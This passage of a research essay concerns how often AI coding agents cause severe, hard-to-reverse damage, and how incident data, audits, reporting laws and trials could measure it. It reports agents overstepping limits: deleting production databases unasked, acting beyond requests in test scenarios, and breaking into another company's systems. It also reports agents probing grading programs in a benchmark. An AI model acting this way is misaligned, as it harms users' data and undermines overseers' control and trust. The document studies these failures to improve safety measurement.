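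The two groups of sessions may also have differed from the start. Auto mode was optional at the time, so anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves used manual approval for their most dangerous work. That would make manual approval look worse even if both methods were equally good at stopping harm. Many people in manual mode also have allow rules so broad that almost any command can run without a prompt, while auto mode sets such rules aside. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no human was asked to approve.

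The comparison still has some value despite these problems. The gap held at every severity level, and it is in the same direction as the result of the experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode caught far more of the planted commands than people did. But the comparison doesn't measure how often either kind of session goes badly wrong.

OpenAI has reported about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of its own agents' runs, but an alert doesn't mean an agent harmed anything. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh doesn't say how many sessions the incidents came from.

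### Tests

Researchers who run tests know exactly how many runs there were and what happened in each, but they pick tasks that are likely to go wrong.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents ordinary requests and checked whether they did more than the user had asked. In one scenario, the user wants a folder of five files tidied. Two are trash, but another that looks like an old leftover holds the only copy of the company's production credentials. Over about 7,500 runs of 500 scenarios, the agents overstepped in 10.8% of runs on average, with rates from 0.2% to 27.7% depending on the pairing of agent and model.

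Every scenario contains a trap. The researchers tested each scenario with scripted behavior ranging from cautious to reckless, and kept it only if the reckless script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. This makes sense for comparing agents, because a task that can't go wrong can't show how they differ. But it means the 10.8% rate applies only when a hazard is present, as do the harm rates in Wang and colleagues' replications, and most real sessions presumably contain no such trap.

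The result also depends on the agent program, its permission settings and its instructions, which vary between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent program that stops to ask before continuing. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, adding a paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to touch cut Sonnet's rate in Claude Code from 15.8% to 3.9%. The bar for overstepping is low, since reading a sensitive file without permission counts.

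*SNARE* (2026) adapted its scenarios to bring out the same kind of behavior instead of using a fixed set. The agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, nearly twice the earlier average. The two studies used different sets of models, which may account for some of the increase, but searching for tasks that go wrong will also turn up more of them.

A single task can also account for much of a total. *InfraBench* (2026) tested agents on setting up and repairing servers and databases, which is closer to the work behind the famous deletions. Reviewers flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, spread over 16 of 515 trials. Of those 27, 22 were attempts to probe the grading program, and 19 of those attempts came from one database recovery task. Only three flagged commands were destructive. In one case, the agent deleted a live copy of the database data it was supposed to repair. *InfraBench* warns against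 reading its counts as a calibrated risk rate.

### The nearest thing to a rate per session

Tang and colleagues' study comes closest to the count a developer would want. They found eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,870. Because there were so few episodes, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly one in 1,000 to one in 3,700, and it accounts only for chance. Their percentages imply that six of the eleven happened in terminal sessions (about one in 1,400 such sessions) and five in sessions inside a code editor (about one in 2,400), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

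Labeling errors could affect the count more than chance. A model graded severity, and its grades often differed from those of experts. It labeled 1,361 episodes "easily reversed." If 1% of them were really hard to reverse, the total would rise from 11 to about 25, or one in 820 sessions. But some of the eleven may not have been very serious. In one, an agent downgraded software packages in an environment for training models, which is a nuisance but probably not a disaster.

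The sessions aren't typical either. They come from developers who published their logs, and a developer whose agent wiped a server might well keep that transcript private. *AgentLogs* describes SWE-chat, which supplied 5,785 of the sessions, as biased toward successful outcomes because developers had to install a logging tool and commit its records. Private company projects, which probably have most of the live customer databases, are underrepresented.

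*RECEIPT* (2026) analyzed 107 sessions from six developers who build and run a commercial product for reviewing documents. These sessions averaged about 855 tool calls, nearly eight times as many as in SWE-chat, and 42% of the main agents' shell commands involved web infrastructure such as servers, containers and databases. If risk grew in proportion to the number of tool calls, a rate of one in 1,870 sessions would become about one in 240 for this team. The actual rate might be higher, because the commands can reach servers and databases, or much lower if the team has good safeguards. The sample is too small to tell, since even 107 sessions without a severe failure would rule out only rates above about 3%.

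Larger sets of sessions exist, but nobody appears to have published a count of the severe failures in them. Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to study how they use the product. If severe failures occurred once in 10,000 sessions, that sample would contain about 40. The 635,886 sessions in *AgentLogs* are open to any researcher, but each ran in a fresh sandbox, so a count from them would describe an unusually protected setting.

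Insurers are another possible source, because they know how many policies they have sold and how many claims they have paid, but none appears to have published a claim rate for severe agent failures. Such a rate would also have to be converted carefully into a rate per session. If companies that each ran 100,000 agent sessions a year made one claim per 100 policy-years, that would be one claim in 10 million sessions. The failure rate could be many times higher, because a company doesn't claim for a loss that is below its deductible or excluded by its policy, and it may have little to claim if it gets its data back the next day.

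### How far the counts narrow the range

| Source | Count | Out of | Who chose the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 81 records with real harm | 336 published events in which a generative agent acted | People who disclosed events, then the researchers |
| Zhong and colleagues | 158 confirmed cases of file damage or leaks | 290 public reports | People who posted reports, then the researchers |
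| *Scheming in the wild* | 698 incidents | 183,420 transcripts posted on X | People who posted, then the researchers' search terms |
| *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* | 0.8% apparently irreversible | 998,481 tool calls | Anthropic, at random from its API traffic |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions | 6.3% (manual) and 2.4% (auto mode) with serious unrequested harm | Flagged sessions, number unpublished | Anthropic's safety pipeline |
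| Qu and colleagues | 10.8% with an out-of-scope action | About 7,500 test runs | Researchers, who put a trap in every scenario |
| *SNARE* | 19.51% with an out-of-scope action | 10,000 test runs | Researchers, by searching for revealing scenarios |
| *InfraBench* | 27 flagged commands, 3 of them destructive | 16,511 commands in 515 trials | Test designers |
| Tang and colleagues | 11 hard-to-reverse episodes | 20,574 sessions | Developers who published their logs |

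Among developers who publish their logs, agents caused damage that was hard to reverse and that the developer objected to in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 4,000 sessions, assuming the labels are about right. These counts can't be used to estimate a range for severe failures per session across all developers, because they cover milder damage in a narrower group.

Very high rates are also implausible for that group. If there had been one severe failure per 100 sessions, the logs would have contained about 206, and the researchers would have had to miss about 95% of them. No similar limit exists for teams whose agents work on live systems every day.

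The catalogs show only that the minimum rate is above zero. If developers had run a billion sessions during the period that Zhong and colleagues covered, the 158 confirmed cases would put the minimum at about one in 6 million sessions. With ten billion sessions, it would be about one in 63 million. Neither minimum is very useful, and not all 158 cases were severe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the evidence on running coding agents, also calls the data on prevalence sparse, but argues that this doesn't settle how urgently a team should protect an exposed production system.

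If Ana's estimate of one severe failure in 1,000 sessions were right, the published logs would contain about 21, but the researchers found at most 11. She looks somewhat too pessimistic about open-source work, though she could still be right about a team like the one in *RECEIPT*. Ben's estimate of one in a million implies about 0.02 severe failures in the same logs. He is probably far too optimistic about these sessions if even one of the eleven episodes was truly severe, but his estimate is consistent with the logs if the worst outcome was somebody losing a day's unsaved work.

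## The incident data that would correct these beliefs

Nobody yet has the data to tell whether Ana or Ben is right about teams whose agents work on live systems. To settle the question, a dataset would need a row for every session, including the uneventful ones, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of sessions. The agent program could fill in most of each row automatically, and a person would have to add details only after a failure or a near miss.

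### What to record

| Field | What goes in it | Mistaken belief it would correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Every session, with its length and number of tool calls | "I keep reading about deletions, so they must be common" |
| Model and tool version | The exact model, agent program and standing instructions | "My clean record from last year covers this month's version" |
| Permission mode | Prompts, allow rules and sandbox, and whether a person approved the harmful action | "A session with prompts is a supervised session" |
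| Hazards within reach | Production credentials, tests that share the live database, missing or deletable backups | "The average risk is my risk" |
| Severity | Money lost, hours of outage, people affected | "Every reported incident is a disaster" |
| Reversibility | What came back, how long it took and what it cost | "Deleted means gone" |
| Whether the user asked | The user's request, and a score for how clearly it covered the action | "The agent went rogue", or "the user told it to" |
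| Near misses | Harmful actions that failed, and what stopped them | "Nothing happened, so it was safe" |
| How the event was found | User, automatic flag, random audit or outside report | "The failures we know of are all the failures" |

The hazards field probably matters most, and it is hard to fill in afterwards. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and the sources for 390 of them don't describe how any safeguard performed. Information on reversibility and financial loss was also too sparse to analyze. The agent program would have to record this information during the session.

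The incident data would also have to record hazards in the sessions where nothing went wrong. If nine out of ten severe failures happen with live database access, but nine out of ten of all sessions have such access, the rate of severe failures is the same with and without it.

A simple scan for database passwords would have missed Crane's token for managing web domains. A better check would query the cloud provider for the permissions of each key on the machine, then store those permissions without storing the key.

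Incident records need separate fields for severity and reversibility, and both fields need to allow corrections. A row written the day after the PocketOS deletion would have recorded three months of lost data, but the incident turned out to be an outage of more than 30 hours with no permanent loss. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for makers of the most capable models, allows for such corrections by calling for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

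The same code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise." This definition is too loose for counting, because every session in which the agent could reach a production key might qualify. A stricter rule would count only sessions in which the agent attempted a specific harmful action, which would exclude blocked commands that would have been harmless. Each record would also state whether a safeguard, a person or luck prevented the harm.

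Some developers would find the data useful even without an overall rate. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had no reliable way to assess whether their precautions worked. A table of permission modes, hazards and near misses would at least let them see which precautions had prevented an incident.

### How many sessions a useful rate takes

With rare failures, chance alone makes the count vary by roughly its own square root. If researchers observe k failures, the 95% margin of error is therefore about 1.96/√k of the estimate. For a margin of 20%:

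1.96/√k = 0.2, so k = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96

At one failure in 10,000 sessions, collecting 96 failures takes 960,000 sessions. The invented company's 100 developers would need almost ten years to run that many, while a large vendor would need far less time. At the same rate, Anthropic's 400,000 Claude Code sessions would include about 40 failures, enough for a margin of error of about 31%.

Comparing two groups takes a different formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

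n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

sessions. Telling two failures in 10,000 from one in 10,000 takes about 235,000 sessions per group. If the rates are closer, say 1.2 and 1 in 10,000, it takes about 4.3 million per group. A vendor that announces a 20% safer release on the basis of a few hundred thousand sessions is mostly reporting noise.

Sessions with a serious hazard fail more often, so researchers need fewer of them to observe the same number of failures. At the invented company's rates, observing 96 failures would take about 107,000 sessions with live database access, but 8.6 million without it.

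All these figures assume that sessions are independent, but sessions from the same developer aren't. If risk varies between developers as much as it does under the Beta(0.1, 999.9) prior used earlier, 1,000 sessions from one developer provide only about as much information as 500 sessions from different people, and the total rises from 960,000 sessions to 1.9 million. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by taking fewer sessions from each of more developers. With 100 sessions each from about 10,500 developers, the total is roughly 1.05 million.

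### Auditing the sessions nobody flagged

Having enough sessions doesn't help if the failures in them go unnoticed. Suppose a vendor's safety pipeline flags 2,000 of a million sessions, and reviewers find 60 severe failures among those 2,000. The reviewers then draw 10,000 of the other 998,000 sessions at random and find one more. Scaled up, that is

998,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 100 missed failures

The total would then be about 160, and the pipeline would have caught fewer than four in ten.

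One failure is weak evidence. The 95% interval for missed failures runs from about 3 to about 560. Even if the reviewers found none, there could still be about 300 by the rule of three. To show that the pipeline catches at least half of all failures, they would need to audit about 50,000 sessions and find no failures.

Reviewers can do better by auditing a larger share of the dangerous sessions. If 100,000 of the million sessions had live database access, and an audit of 10,000 of those found no failures, reviewers could estimate that they had missed at most about 30 failures in that group. They would still need to sample the remaining sessions and weight each audited session by the number of sessions it represents.

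Auditing unflagged sessions from each mode would also supply one of the numbers missing from Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode.

Using a model as the reviewer makes large audits practical but creates a version of the cab problem. If one session in 10,000 contains a severe failure and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, a million sessions will produce about 1,000 false reports and at most 100 true ones. People could manage to check all of these roughly 1,100 reports, but they would also have to read some of the sessions the model passed to find out what it misses. Because a log often ends before anyone discovers the damage, auditors should also ask users a few weeks later whether they found anything missing.

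### Estimating what nobody reported

Some failures happen in sessions that a vendor can't read. A second, independent list of failures makes it possible to estimate how many there are by capture–recapture, the method behind the Dutch ransomware estimates. Biologists use it to count fish. They mark some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ failures, with m on both, the estimated total is

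N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a vendor finds 60 severe failures in a year, developers report 40 to an independent body, and 12 are on both lists. The developers reported 12 of the vendor's 60, or 20%. If they reported the same share of all failures, their 40 reports are 20% of the total:

N = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists name 88 different failures, and an estimated 112 more are on neither, for a total of about 200. This estimate is rough because only 12 failures appear on both lists. The 95% interval for the total is about 120 to 265.

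The formula underestimates the total when the same failures tend to appear on both lists. A wiped production database is likely to trigger the vendor's alarms and also to make a developer file a report, while a quietly corrupted table may do neither. If this raised the overlap from 12 failures to 24, the estimate would be 100, half the true total. In the worst case, the vendor copies every developer report into its own list. That list grows to 88, all 40 developer reports match, and the estimate is 88 × 40 / 40 = 88. This is the number of failures already listed, so the estimate leaves out every unreported one.

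Too little overlap causes the opposite error. If developers mostly reported failures that they thought the vendor had missed, there might be only four matches, which would give an estimate of 600. Failing to match reports of the same failure has the same effect, and anonymous reports are hard to match. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports that its curator had to review every proposed link by hand to merge 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. It also warns that those duplicates can't show how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random.

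A random audit makes a much better second list because it doesn't favor failures that developers have already reported. If auditors find 20 failures and developers had reported four of them, the reporting rate is about 20%. But if failures occur once in 10,000 sessions, auditors would need to check about 200,000 sessions to find 20.

### Lessons from planes, cars and data breaches

Other industries have collected data on rare failures for decades, and their systems provide different kinds of information. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections encourage candid accounts of near misses that would otherwise stay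 private. However, *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that NASA combines several reports of one incident into one record and states that the reports can't show how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common.

US crash reporting for automated vehicles comes closer. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. It doesn't require them to report mileage, but Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million of those miles with estimates for human drivers. That was enough to study injuries, but far short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for fatalities. The comparison is also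 difficult because many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, while Waymo has to report its own.

Breach notification laws make companies tell customers or regulators when certain personal data has leaked. The resulting list of breaches has no denominator, so it can't give a breach rate. The VERIS Community Database, a public catalog of breaches, carries a warning that legal requirements skew which cases it contains. An industry with strict disclosure rules can therefore appear to have more breaches than a less careful industry with no such rules.

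To measure an incident rate for coding agents, it would make sense to copy the vehicle model and make reporting of exposure compulsory too. The aviation model would be better for finding hazards that nobody had thought to look for.

### Would the law capture a deleted database?

Suppose a coding agent deletes a small company's customer database without being asked, and the company permanently loses three months of bookings worth $200,000. Few current AI laws would require anyone to report it.

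| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is this deletion reportable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reporting starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Perhaps, if it counts as serious harm to property |

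California's law covers "critical safety incidents". According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The deletion would have to cost 5,000 times as much to reach $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

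Even alarming incidents can fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

New York's definitions are almost the same (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), but companies will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The state opened its registration portal in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so neither would cover an agent running on a smaller open model. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that agents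 and open models urgently need independent incident reporting.

Even if a deletion did qualify, the report would contain little that a developer could use. Both states' forms have four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither form has a field for the number of sessions or the permission mode. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public can expect at most anonymized totals, which California's emergency office must start producing in 2027 and New York's new office in 2028. New York's office can also write rules that might include more reporting after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

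The EU has two incident-reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, but not ordinary coding agents. A 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The other already applies and requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These incidents include "serious harm to property", which signatories to the voluntary code have 15 days to report.

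It is unclear whether losing a database counts as serious harm to property. The nearest official guide is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), though it concerns only high-risk systems. It treats damage as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose, and sets a minimum of 5% of the purchase price, which is hard to apply to a database that nobody bought. It also considers whether the property can be restored, so a deletion like the one at PocketOS, where all the data was recovered, would be less likely to count. It excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and a vendor could argue that leaving a production key in a stray file is such an error.

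The model's maker also has to find out about the incident. Signatories to the voluntary code are asked to check news reports and social media for incidents, which would have turned up Crane's post within hours. These checks would probably miss a company that restored its database and told nobody, so what makers find is partly shaped by the same filters that distort the public record.

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation might do better, because it counts the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach, not only its theft. If a deleted customer database puts those customers at risk, the company responsible for the data generally has to notify a regulator within 72 hours. But the company doesn't have to say whether an AI agent caused the loss, so the regulator may never be able to identify these cases.

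In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explained that no broad US federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior. In October, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for this, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In one of the events behind this, which caused little harm, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website when a practice form failed to load. A good dataset would include this kind of unrequested action, and this one became public because Anthropic chose to disclose it. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according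 to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### Who should collect the data

Vendors are the obvious source of incident data because their programs already run the sessions. They can measure how much agents are used, record versions and permission modes, and check for hazards on a scale nobody else can match. They see much less of what happens afterwards, such as whether the backup worked or what the outage cost.

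Vendors also profit from a low failure rate, and they can easily lower it without improving the agent. If a vendor's program starts a new session after every lunch break and the number of sessions doubles, the failure rate per session halves. A program could also ask a vague question before each risky command, so that any damage counts as something the user had approved. To prevent this, vendors would have to settle their definitions before collecting the data, and publish rates per million tool calls and per developer-year as well as per session.

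A vendor can count sessions and hazards without reading anyone's code, so privacy is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Audits do require reading code, and the developers who agree to them may work on less sensitive projects than those who refuse. The vendor should therefore publish how the two groups differ in permission modes and hazards, which it can measure without opening a transcript.

Outside assessors working inside a vendor could draw the audit sample themselves, inspect the raw logs and check whether a definition had quietly changed, which would make the figures much harder to game. But an assessor who needs the vendor's permission to publish, or its funding to continue, has a reason to avoid a fight over one bad number. The arrangement works best if the contract specifies in advance what will be published and when. It also lets more outsiders read customers' transcripts, and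 the assessors still see only what one vendor's records show.

Developers know the rest of that story, and in anonymous reports they could describe the missing backup, the cost and the odd shortcut that exposed the key. People are more candid when their employer can't identify them, but true anonymity is difficult in a small industry. "A company that makes car rental software, late April" is enough to identify PocketOS. An open inbox also attracts hoaxes, and a competitor could fill it with complaints about a rival's product.

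Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. This resembles the bargain offered to pilots, but it would protect vendors and do nothing for a developer who fears being fired over a deleted table.

The inbox's biggest weakness is that it has no denominator. Researchers could get one by surveying a random sample of developers, including people who have stopped using agents. To protect respondents, the survey could use a version of randomized response, a method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully whether an agent caused them a severe failure in the past year. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, so a "yes"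 doesn't prove that the respondent had such a failure.

A quarter of respondents will say "yes" because of a coin flip, and half will answer truthfully. If 9.5% of developers have had a severe failure, the share expected after 1,000 sessions each at a rate of one failure in 10,000 sessions, then 29.75% will say "yes". The researchers subtract 25 percentage points and double the result to recover the 9.5%. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points. That is three times the margin for a direct question if everyone answered it honestly, but people may not.

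The best arrangement is probably for vendors to count the sessions, outsiders to choose which ones to audit, and a body that neither sells agents nor punishes anyone to collect incident reports. NASA has played that last role in aviation for fifty years.

### Would a published rate change anything?

Developers might read an accurate rate and not change their behavior. In the gambling experiments, warnings had less effect on people who already had safe experience, and most developers who see a published rate will have months of such experience. People who overestimate the risk could also become less careful after seeing the rate.

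A trial could find out. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues talk, to one of three versions of the screen where developers set an agent's permissions:

- the usual screen
- the same screen with the overall rate, such as one severe failure in 10,000 sessions
- the same screen with the rate for the developer's own setup, such as nine in 10,000 with live database access, and a button that removes the access

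The researchers would ask developers for a numerical estimate of the rate, which existing surveys leave out, before and after showing them the published figure. The estimates would help separate developers who didn't believe the figure from those who believed it and changed nothing.

The main outcome should be whether the agent can still delete live data 30 days later. If a message cuts the share of developers whose agents can do this from 10% to 7%, the trial needs about 1,350 developers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The researchers could also repeat Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command. Detecting a rise in refusals from the paid testers' 13.6% to 20% would take about 530 developers per group. Both group sizes would have to be larger to allow for teammates behaving alike.

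Counting actual failures would be more convincing but much slower. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from one in 10,000 sessions to one in 20,000 takes about 470,000 sessions per group. Only a vendor could easily run a trial that large. The vendor would have to find failures by auditing random sessions, because developers who have just read about failures may notice and report more of them.

The setup-specific message seems the most promising because developers can act on it once and then forget it. But a developer who learns that the rate without live access is one in 90,000 may sensibly stop reading prompts, then get a production key for an urgent job three months later and still not read them. The trial should therefore check everyone again after six months and show one group the new rate when their access changes.
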